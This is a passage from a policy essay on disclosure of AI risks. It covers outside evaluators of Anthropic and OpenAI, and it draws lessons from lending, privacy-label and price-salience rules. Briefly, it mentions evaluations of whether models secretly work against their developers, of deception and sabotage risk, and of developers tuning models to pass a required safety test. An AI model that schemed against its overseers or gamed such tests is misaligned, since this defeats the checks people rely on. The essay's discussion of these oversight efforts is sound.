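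Three weeks later METR published a major report on Anthropic, but on terms that gave the company more control. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, perhaps because the work had begun before the October announcement. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

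METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusion, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence shows.

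By reading the private version of an Anthropic report, METR could see what one carefully worded public sentence left out. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording would have been equally true if the figure had been 1.1. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

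Anthropic's redaction rights have not prevented unfavourable findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

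Redactions have not always been so extensive. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read all five passages that were missing from the public version. A reader can roughly guess what five missing passages might change, but that is much harder when most of the key evidence is missing.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also wants rival developers to learn from each other's safety work. Anthropic worries that rivals will learn how to build stronger models. Publishing evidence raises less of that concern in a report on how a company tests for deception, for example, than in one on how it speeds up its research, where rivals may be able to use the evidence as instructions.

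A British parliamentary committee tried to get around this conflict by asking Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. His argument seems right in principle, though Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks. Anthropic had commissioned the report voluntarily, and no law required it to give the committee the full text, whereas platforms must give European regulators their full audits.

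### OpenAI's four assessors

A year earlier, outside testers of OpenAI's models had much weaker rights. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that testers needed the company's written approval to publish anything. The contracts also made their terms confidential, so a tester might have been unable to explain what it had agreed to leave out.

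In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside groups that would work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope of each pilot appears in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

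| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six staff for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
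| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The procedure protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but when OpenAI declines to confirm, a reader would learn only that something is missing.

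Transluce's limit could matter more, because its public report could not include a serious problem found in an internal-only model, even though OpenAI's employees might be using that model every day. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

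Delaying a report can help the company without hiding anything permanently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit. But a report that appears months later doesn't help a bank that approves an upgrade in the first week after its release.

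OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees help an outsider find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

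The most useful new term is probably the right to describe the restrictions, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. It lets readers know when something has been left out, although they still can't assume that every redaction hides bad news. Apollo's terms also forbid OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but only someone who can see the redacted material can judge whether OpenAI has followed that rule. Apollo can see it, and Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither set of terms gives a public authority the right to see what was redacted.

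## Standard forms: Truth in Lending, privacy labels and AI templates

Banks and journalists would find weak test results more easily if every developer had to report them in the same way. A standard format fixes the items, definitions and layout that every discloser must use. American lenders have had to follow one since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which set a single measure for the cost of a loan. In experiments, good forms have greatly improved borrowers' understanding of loans. But lenders also found charges that the measure left out. Privacy labels on phone apps are easy to read but often wrong.

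### One loan with several true prices

Suppose a shop sells a $1,000 sofa on credit, and the buyer pays in 12 monthly instalments of $93.33. She pays $1,120 altogether, so the credit costs her $120. Before the Act, the shop could have quoted her an "add-on rate" of 12%, because $120 is 12% of $1,000. But she pays off part of the debt every month, so on average she owes only about $559 over the year, and $120 is about 21.5% of that.

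The Act requires lenders to disclose the higher figure, the annual percentage rate (APR). To calculate it, a lender finds the monthly rate r at which the payments exactly repay the loan,

1,000 = 93.33/(1 + r) + 93.33/(1 + r)² + … + 93.33/(1 + r)¹²,

and multiplies it by 12. Here r is 1.788%. In the first month the buyer owes $17.88 in interest, and the other $75.45 of her payment cuts the debt to $924.55. The next month's interest is $16.53, and so on until the twelfth payment clears the debt.

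*The Long History of "Truth in Lending"* (Fleming, 2018) describes another way some banks quoted a low rate. On a $100 loan at "6%", the bank deducted $6 in interest and a $2 fee at the start, handed over $92 and collected $100 in instalments over the year. The borrower paid $8 for the use of $46 on average, a rate of more than 17%. Many states capped interest at 6%, so the banks had a legal as well as a commercial reason to quote that number.

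Add-on rates also had an innocent explanation. Durkin (2008) points out in *Should Consumer Disclosures Be Updated?* that shop staff could work them out with a pencil, whereas the APR was notoriously hard to calculate before electronic calculators.

Many lenders wanted to disclose only the charge in dollars, but that figure doesn't account for how long the borrower keeps the money. Durkin compares a two-month loan of $222.22, which costs $22.22, with a 22-month loan of $2,222.22, which costs $222.22. Both charges are 10% of the amount borrowed, but the APR is 79% on the short loan and 10% on the long one.

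### Fifty years of argument over the right measure

Fleming traces the dispute to the 1910s, when a group of small lenders agreed on a model state law with the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity that studied small loans. The law let these lenders charge more than the usual legal limit but required them to state all their charges as one monthly rate, typically 3.5%. Some of them came to see this as "a very severe handicap in attracting business", since other lenders went on quoting 6% a year. The American Bankers Association replied that the monthly rate was the confusing one, because it didn't tell borrowers how many dollars they would pay. One banker said people mistook 3% a month for 3% a year.

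An AI developer that voluntarily reports the least flattering measure, such as an attacker's success rate within 100 attempts, is at the same disadvantage. Competition therefore gives developers little reason to agree on a demanding common measure, and a legal requirement would protect those that want to use one.

In 1960, Senator Paul Douglas, a former economics professor, proposed requiring lenders to disclose an annual rate. His opponents said they supported disclosure but not his version. Senator Wallace Bennett asked several experts to calculate the rate on a $20 battery with a $2 finance charge. The task reportedly took at least 25 minutes, and the answers differed by more than ten percentage points. Douglas wanted borrowers to know that they were paying 12% and not 6%, and he didn't expect great precision.

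Congress took eight years to pass the Truth in Lending Act. The Act settled the experts' disagreement by prescribing how to calculate the APR, and Durkin notes that the definition has not changed since.

### What the annual rate leaves out

The formula depends on which costs a lender has to count. Bennett warned that shops might move the cost of credit into the price of the goods. A shop that charges every customer $1,120 for the sofa, including those who pay cash, can truthfully advertise free credit.

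Lenders can also charge fees that fall outside the legal definition of a "finance charge". Under the federal rules, for example, an application fee doesn't count if the lender charges it to every applicant, including those it rejects. If the sofa buyer pays a $60 fee of this kind, she effectively borrows only $940 for the same monthly payments. Her true rate is about 33.6%, but the lender still discloses 21.5%.

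Thirty-five years after the Act, Rohner and Durkin still found it hard to say what belongs in the finance charge (*TILA "Finance" and "Other" Charges in Open-End Credit*). In *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Renuart and Thompson (2008) describe how the APR became less useful to borrowers over a long period. A standard AI test could lose its value in the same way. If the test counted only attacks in English, a developer could make its model very safe in English and do no safety work in other languages.

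Attempts to close such gaps tend to lengthen the rules. The Federal Reserve warns in its compliance manual that following the regulation without the official commentary is "virtually impossible". Between 1969 and 1980, borrowers filed more than 17,000 federal lawsuits over errors in the forms. Congress responded with a simplification law in 1980. Rohner (1981) concluded that the law solved some problems, ignored others and introduced new complexity.

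Home buyers also received a second set of forms about the same loan, because a separate law from 1974 required it. In 1996 Congress told two agencies to merge the forms, but they concluded that they couldn't without new legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Congress ordered a merger again in 2010, and lenders began using the combined forms in 2015. Griffin's *Does new CFPB mortgage disclosure comply with Truth in Lending Act?* found that the new forms still ran to three pages for the estimate that borrowers receive after applying and five for the final version.

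### Lenders, enforcement and people who misjudge rates

Lenders have a strong reason to avoid quoting the APR, because most people underestimate it when they see only the payments. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) uses a 1983 national survey that asked people about buying $1,000 of furniture on a 12-month payment plan. People first guessed how much they would pay in total, then what interest rate that implied. The most common total was about $1,200, which implies an APR of about 35%. More than 98% of people underestimated the rate implied by their own total, and the median error was 25 percentage points. About a fifth gave the add-on rate, which is the total interest divided by the original loan amount.

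A lender can profit from this mistake without knowing which customers make it. Stango and Zinman describe a lender offering a $10,000 car loan at "either 10 percent, or 48 low monthly payments of $278". The payments imply a rate of 15%. Customers who can judge rates choose the 10% loan, and many of the others choose the $278 payments.

The law required both banks and finance companies to disclose the APR, but regulators inspected banks regularly, while finance companies mainly had to fear lawsuits from borrowers. The simplification law, which took effect in April 1981, made it harder for borrowers to win those lawsuits and reduced the cost to lenders that lost. If disclosure protects borrowers who misjudge rates, those borrowers should have started to pay more at finance companies after that date, compared with what other borrowers paid and with what they themselves paid on bank loans.

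Stango and Zinman found this pattern in about 3,100 loans. Households that misjudged rates more paid interest rates roughly 3 to 4 percentage points higher when they borrowed from finance companies under the weaker rules, but not significantly higher elsewhere. On a typical car loan, the extra interest equaled 6% to 8% of the amount borrowed.

They compared different loans to the same household to rule out the possibility that these borrowers were simply riskier customers. The estimates are not very precise, though, and in the most complete model without that comparison, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The later version of the study, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011), also reports that compliance costs seem to raise interest rates for everyone, so the net effect on rates is unclear.

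If the main finding is right, differences in enforcement explain why the same legal duty protected vulnerable borrowers at one kind of lender but not at another. That is a bad sign for AI rules under which officials rarely inspect anything.

### A three-page form for mortgages

In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), Federal Trade Commission economists Lacko and Pappalardo tested whether a better form would help borrowers. They designed a three-page prototype from scratch, with a summary of the main costs on the first page and details on the other two. They then recruited 819 people in 12 places who had recently taken out mortgages. Half answered questions about two imaginary loans using the existing forms, and the other half used the prototype.

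People with the existing forms got 61% of the answers right, and people with the prototype got 80%. The gain was larger for complicated loans (22 percentage points) than for simple ones (16). Borrowers with good and poor credit records did about equally badly with the existing forms and gained about equally from the prototype.

| What borrowers had to find | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
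|---|---|---|
| Total up-front costs | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing in two years | 68% | 44% |
| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |
| APR | 20% | 5% |

These gains came partly from the layout, but much of the improvement came from better choices about what lenders had to disclose and how definite they had to be. The existing forms had no line for total up-front costs, so borrowers had to find the parts and add them up. They also stated only that a borrower who repaid early "may" owe a penalty, while the prototype stated whether she would.

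The last rows of the table are less encouraging. With the prototype, 95% of borrowers could find the APR, but 24% couldn't identify the cheaper loan. With either form, three in ten didn't notice that the loan had a large final payment, and a borrower who isn't expecting such a payment could lose her house.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) got similar results when it tested the forms that lenders began using in 2015. In Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013), 858 people in 20 locations each spent an hour answering questions about either the old forms or the new ones. They got 59.3% of the answers right with the old forms and 76.2% with the new. Scores rose most on questions about the final terms of a loan, from 42.1% to about 69%. They rose from 57.3% to 81.4% on questions comparing two loan offers, and from 70.0% to 80.5% on questions about a single offer.

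This is good evidence for anyone who wants a bank to be able to compare two AI models. The sponsor was testing its own forms, and its staff wrote the questions and answer keys. But the advantage was about the same for experienced and inexperienced borrowers, for fixed and adjustable rates, and for easy and difficult loans, so a few convenient questions probably don't explain it.

### Understanding a loan and choosing a better one

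Both tests measured how well people in a quiet room understood hypothetical loans, not whether borrowers went on to get cheaper mortgages. A borrower who understands her costs may still have no better offer, or may learn them too late to look for one. Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed borrowers before their experiment and found that some had spent a lot of time comparing loans but still misunderstood the one they chose. Others had relied on a loan officer or broker to explain the terms.

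Besides making the forms easier to understand, the CFPB's rule restricts when a lender can charge more for settlement services than it estimated, according to the agency's announcement of the forms. Without this limit, a lender could win customers with a low estimate on a clear form and then raise the fees. An AI form would need a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could report test results for one version of a model and release another, and the bank would compare the wrong products, however careful it was.

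Standard disclosures can also remain hard to understand after decades of use. Public Citizen's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren’t enough* describes a survey about credit-card terms in which more than half of consumers scored below 65%.

### Privacy notices that software can compare

American banks have had a model form for their privacy notices since 2009. Its table lists seven reasons for sharing a customer's data, such as marketing. Beside each reason, the bank must state whether it shares data for that purpose and whether the customer can stop it. The form is optional, but most banks use it because using it correctly counts as complying with the disclosure rules.

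The standard form always puts the answers in the same place, so Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur could use software to compare the notices of 6,191 financial institutions in a study published in 2016. They found large differences between similar banks. They also found some that apparently denied customers a choice the law guarantees, and others that gave contradictory answers. This comparison would have been hard to do with thousands of freely written policies. A standard form can therefore be useful even if few customers read it, because it makes reading easier for the specialists everyone else depends on.

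Simplification seems to do much less for the customers themselves. In another study from 2016, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton asked people online to share intimate details about their sex lives. Some people saw an ordinary privacy notice, while others saw a simplified one or a short warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected to happen to their data or how much they revealed.

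This seems to conflict with the mortgage tests, but the participants had different tasks. The borrowers had to answer questions about a form in front of them. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants wanted to get on with a survey, like the students who spent 14 seconds on NameDrop's terms of service. A good form helps people who are already trying to find something out. A bank's compliance officer is more like the borrowers, and someone who wants a chatbot to plan her holiday is more like the survey participants.

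### Clear labels with wrong answers

Apple has required apps in its store to carry a privacy label since December 2020, and Google introduced one for Android apps in 2022. The labels, which developers fill in themselves, list types of data under a few simple headings, and an app that collects nothing can say so in three words.

In a study published in 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues found tracking software in about four in five of the iPhone apps they examined whose labels declared that they collected no data. Roughly two-thirds of the apps with that label contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them. In 2023, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a company's privacy policy may cover many products besides the app. That is a fair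 criticism of Mozilla's method, but it doesn't apply to the iPhone study, which measured what the apps did.

Some of the discrepancies came from the definitions. On Google's label, a developer doesn't have to report data as shared if it goes to a "service provider". Like the $60 application fee, this data matters to the customer but doesn't appear on the form.

Wrong answers on a label are lies or careless mistakes, and a developer can benefit from them without making the disclosure complex. A clear label may even make wrong answers more harmful. Someone who reads a rambling privacy policy at least knows she hasn't fully understood it, but the words "Data Not Collected" give her no reason to check.

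### Who checks the form?

People who propose AI labels often compare them to nutrition labels on food. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that food labels are a poor model because American authorities barely police them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court orders against misleading labels.

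Federal law doesn't let consumers sue over food labels, but it does let competitors. POM Wonderful, a juice company, sued Coca-Cola over how much pomegranate a drink appeared to contain. AI developers could likewise test each other's public models and challenge false results, but they can't inspect each other's training data.

Companies can also make a form useless by declaring too much. After American law required food companies to declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because a company risks little by declaring an allergen that isn't there. OpenAI and Anthropic state that their training data "may" include consumer information, which is similarly safe for the companies and unhelpful to readers.

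Shen and colleagues find the same weakness in AB 2013, California's training-data law. The state would probably have to enforce it through the unfair-competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties who sue must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A developer that answers fully may give copyright owners evidence for much larger claims, so it could reasonably decide that a vague answer is financially safer.

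A regulator with more money would still have trouble checking the answers. Nobody can measure the size of a model's training data by asking the model questions. Even if the model reproduces a passage word for word, that doesn't prove the passage was in the data, since models can assemble text that never appeared there whole. Shen and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers not to require unverifiable statements unless they also create a way to verify them. For training data, that would mean letting an official or auditor search the data.

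### Two European forms

The EU already has two standard forms for general-purpose AI models. One, the Model Documentation Form, is part of the voluntary Code of Practice. Its fields include the model's release date, size, accepted types of input, training data, and computing and energy use. For each item, the form shows whether the developer must give it to the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, but the public has no right to see the completed form.

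Several of these items have exact units: parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) for size, arithmetic operations for training and megawatt-hours for energy use. Other fields, such as the reasons for important design choices, take free text, which a developer could fill with generic prose. The form also has no table of safety results, which belong in a separate report for the riskiest models. The form would help a bank connect a model to its systems, but not decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

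The Commission's template for training-data summaries is the only one the public can read. Shen and colleagues contrast it with AB 2013 because European officials have specified what developers must publish, where and by when, and have been able to fine them since August 2026.

The template is better than California's list of questions, but it still allows vague answers. A developer states the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle range is 10,000 times the lower limit. Anthropic would at least have to replace its "billions of tokens" with one of these ranges, and a developer that used 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, would have to tick the top one.

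A large developer that collects text from the web must list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. A newspaper could probably find itself on that list, but an illustrator with a small website probably couldn't, and she still wouldn't know whether the developer had used her work. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used, but they need only disclose that licensing deals with rights holders exist. These limits protect commercial secrets, which is reasonable, but they also make the template more useful to big publishers than to small ones.

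### A hundred items or six

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, propose a far more ambitious form with 100 items, from the wages of data workers to how the developer enforces its rules for users. They found that social-media companies each chose the statistics in their own transparency reports, so readers couldn't compare the reports. In their design, someone other than the developer therefore chooses the items. Developers would have to put all the information in one place, in a fixed structure, and explain the context and method behind each figure.

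A comparison of the form with six government policies and voluntary codes from 2023 and early 2024 found that 57 of the 100 items appeared in none of them. That count measures how much of the form governments hadn't asked for, but it doesn't measure how much of it readers need. For 18 items, no major developer had published anything that could serve as an example.

A useful rule would require developers that decline to answer an item to leave it on the form and explain why. Readers could then find the gap in the same place on every form, instead of having to notice that a topic is missing from a 300-page card. If most developers answer an item, the few that don't will also attract suspicion, which makes it harder to hide a bad answer by not answering.

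Bommasani and colleagues are most helpful on test scores. When Google introduced its Gemini model, it compared the model's score with GPT-4's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemini was given 32 examples and could reason step by step before answering, while GPT-4 was given five and had to answer directly. Both scores were real results on the same test. Other researchers found that using different software to run MMLU could change which model came first. A form with a box for "MMLU score" would therefore have standardised the name of the measure but let developers choose how to measure it.

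Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a fact sheet with only six items: the date when the model's knowledge ends, its release date, its languages, the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and results on well-established benchmarks. Only developers of base models, which other companies adapt, would have to publish it. Perault wrote the proposal for a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from light rules, and he openly defends start-ups.

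The first five items are easy to provide and check, and a traveller might well want to know that a chatbot's knowledge ends in April. But SB 53 already requires developers to publish the release date and languages, and no item covers safety tests, so the developer with the 9% biology result could complete the sheet without mentioning it. Perault would also give developers "some flexibility in format", which would weaken the comparison a form is meant to allow.

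Perault's legal argument deserves more attention because American courts accept compulsory commercial disclosures most readily when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. The Ninth Circuit has blocked two Californian laws that required technology companies to give opinions, one on risks to children and the other on how they moderate content. A form that required a developer to predict how dangerous its model might become could face the same objection. Requiring the developer to report how often the model failed a named test seems safer, because the answer is a number rather than an opinion. The constitutional rule may therefore lead lawmakers to require measured results, which are also the hardest disclosures to obscure.

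| Proposal | Who would see it | Best-defined items | What a bank would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Size, computing, energy | Safety results |
| EU training-data template | Everyone | Main web domains, names of large public datasets | Anything about the model's behaviour |
| Foundation Model Transparency Reports | Everyone | Items chosen by outsiders, with methods | A short list of the items that matter to it |
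| AI Model Facts | Everyone | Dates, languages, headquarters | Safety results and a fixed format |

### Which AI facts could a form hold?

The APR formula has lasted because a loan is always a series of payments on known dates. Most facts about AI models are less stable. Some are clearly defined but matter little, and the most important ones tend to depend on tests that soon become too easy for newer models.

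| Fact | Is the definition stable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and languages | Yes | A developer can call an early release a "preview" |
| Computing used in training | Mostly | Outsiders can't check it, and better methods get more ability from the same amount |
| Whether the data includes personal information | Yes | Almost every developer would answer "yes" or "may" |
| Score on a public test | Only with fixed instructions, tools and number of attempts | Developers can train for the test |
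| Change since the last model on the same test | Yes, if both models get the same settings | The developer may choose tests on which the new model improved |
| Overall level of risk | No | It depends on the developer's judgement |

Like the finance charge, a figure for training compute depends on what it includes. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If the form doesn't specify whether to count the larger model's compute, some developers will include it and others won't, and their figures will differ for reasons unrelated to the models. A regulator can settle this with a definition, but developers will keep inventing training methods that the definition doesn't cover.

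Test scores go out of date faster. Leading models now get nearly everything right on MMLU, so requiring MMLU scores on a form would not help readers tell which model is better. A developer can also train its model to refuse the exact questions in a required safety test, which would raise its score even though a slightly different question might still get a dangerous answer.

A standard form could accommodate this if the law fixed how developers report a test and let a public body replace the tests. For each test, the developer would state what counts as a failure, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use, as STREAM recommends for chemical and biological tests. The developer would show the new model's result beside the previous model's, with both tested under the same settings. When the public body introduced a new test, developers would also run the previous model on it,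 so that readers could still compare the two.

On such a form, the biology result that the compliance officer missed would be in one row. It would show that, with one attempt at each request, the previous model gave usable help with 3% of dangerous requests and the new model with 9%. The developer could no longer report how often the old model helped and how often the new one refused. It could still add an explanation underneath, and a specialist could still find the method in the system card.

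The form could require attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that developers couldn't report only the most flattering rate and readers wouldn't have to convert one rate into another. But it should not combine results for biology, cybersecurity and self-harm into a single safety score, because they have no common unit and a developer could raise the total by working on whichever test was easiest to pass.

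Regulators would also have to keep revising the form. Graham points out in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 didn't at first provide for standardised reporting. It took decades of amendments to make company accounts useful, and the accounts depended on accountants, auditors and rating agencies with a professional interest in keeping them reliable. AI models change too quickly for regulators to take that long.

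The mortgage studies suggest an inexpensive way to avoid some of the mistakes. Before adopting a form, a regulator could give it to a few hundred compliance officers and give the existing system cards to a few hundred others, then ask both groups which of two models had got worse, and in what ways. The CFPB ran ten rounds of small tests before its large one, and the Federal Reserve learned from its own testing that "less is more" is often true and that a design that works on paper may fail on a screen. Asking officers to compare the models would measure only their understanding. To find out whether the form changed decisions, the regulator could also ask each officer whether she would approve upgrading from one model to the other.

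## Rules that put the key fact first

Even a good standard form may have sixty rows, and the bank's compliance officer may stop reading after ten. A standard format controls how a developer reports the biology result, while a salience requirement controls where and when readers see it, such as at the top of a system card or beside the button that switches the bank to the new model. A law that required only a standard format would let a lender calculate the APR correctly but print it on page 30, and a law that required only salience would let a shop display, in huge type, a price that excludes delivery.

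Moving a fact is easy to require, and in two field experiments it clearly changed what people bought. But warnings on credit-card statements and summaries in company reports were just as easy to require and achieved very little.

### Ticket fees at the start or the end

StubHub, a ticket resale website, adds a fee of about 15% to the seller's price. From January 2014 it included the fee in every price it displayed. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of American visitors continued to see full prices from the start, and the other half saw the fee only at checkout. Both groups could buy the same tickets for the same total price.

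People who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy a ticket and spent 20.6% more, so showing the full price first cut spending by about 17%.

Some of the extra money went on better seats. A buyer with $100 to spend might choose a ticket listed at $100 and still buy it when the price rises to $115 at checkout. If she had seen full prices, she could have chosen a ticket listed at $87, which comes to about $100 with the fee. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to pick the front rows, and they spent 5.4% more on average than other buyers. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to such upgrades. The true share is probably higher, because the late fee also attracted people who bought cheaper seats, which lowered the average.

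Buyers were free to leave at checkout, and many did. Of those who first saw the fee there, 18.5% completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen it earlier. StubHub still sold more tickets by showing the fee late, because many more people reached checkout. Experience with the site helped only a little, since showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten recorded visits.

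The random assignment had two faults. For the first half hour, everyone who logged in saw the fee late, and too many users of one combination of browser and operating system also saw it late. Blake and colleagues excluded both groups, about a third of the site's users, but the main results were similar with them included. Some people may also have seen both versions by switching from a phone to a laptop. A smaller test in 2012 avoided that problem by randomising soccer matches instead of visitors. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the 33 matches that showed full prices from the start than for the other 66, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

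### A tax that shoppers already knew about

American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. For *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft added a second tag below the usual price tag for about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. The new tags showed the price with the 7.375% tax included. Over three weeks, sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with similar products in the same store and in two other stores.

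A price rise of 7.375% would normally have cut sales of these products by roughly 7% to 11%, so most shoppers had apparently been ignoring the tax. Yet they knew about it, since the typical shopper in a survey correctly identified, for seven out of eight products, whether the tax applied. The tags gave shoppers almost no new information, but showed them the total while they were choosing.

Hundreds of unfamiliar tags might have put people off, so Chetty and colleagues also compared two taxes on beer, one included in the shelf price and one added at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, increases in the included tax reduced beer drinking by about ten times as much as similar increases in the tax added at the till, and the difference persisted over time. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's *Attention Variation and Welfare* also found, in an online shopping experiment with 2,998 consumers, that people underreact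 to less visible taxes.

A bank's officer could similarly read about a safety regression in March and not think of it when she approves the upgrade in May.

### The American rule on total prices

After its experiment, StubHub went back to showing all customers its fees late in the purchase. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), it had been losing business to competitors that didn't show full prices. The small lenders who quoted all their charges as one monthly rate had faced the same problem.

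The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) has applied to tickets for live events and short-term lodging since May 12, 2025. Wherever sellers display a price, they must show the total, including mandatory fees, more prominently than any other price. An FTC lawyer says in Checkbook's *New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets for Concerts* (2026) that the rule is meant to make comparison shopping easier. Checkbook, a consumer magazine, looked at booking sites and found total prices at large hotel groups, Ticketmaster and StubHub.

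StubHub supported the rule in public, but the FTC alleged that it planned to comply late, in stages. The National Football League was about to publish its schedule, one of the site's busiest times of the year, and StubHub left football tickets until last. One ticket advertised at $236 carried a $59 fee. The commercial reason appears in an internal document from the following month: "Lowest lead-in price wins." StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle the case, the FTC announced.

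Sellers seem to be showing total prices, but there is little evidence of how this has affected buyers. StubHub's chief executive had warned that the rule might cut revenue by 10%, according to AltexSoft's *StubHub IPO Pops then Drops, Closes below Expected at $8.1B*. But the value of tickets sold through the site rose by 6% in 2025, or by 18% excluding Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, according to StubHub's *Letter to Stockholders*. Neither figure isolates the effect of the rule. For a similar hotel rule in New York City, the economist Neale Mahoney projects in *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions* that consumers will save search time worth at least $46 million in 2026.

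### Repayment warnings on credit-card statements

Since February 2010, American credit-card statements have had to show how long minimum payments would take to clear the debt, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, uses records of 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The share of accounts paying at the three-year rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%.

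They estimate that the warning saved borrowers at most $57 million a year in interest. The same law's limits on fees saved them $11.9 billion, about two hundred times as much. Keys and Wang (2016), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, found that fewer than 1% of accounts adopted the suggested payment. They estimate that this saved $62 million a year, and that the saving could have exceeded $2 billion if everyone who was anchored to the minimum had switched.

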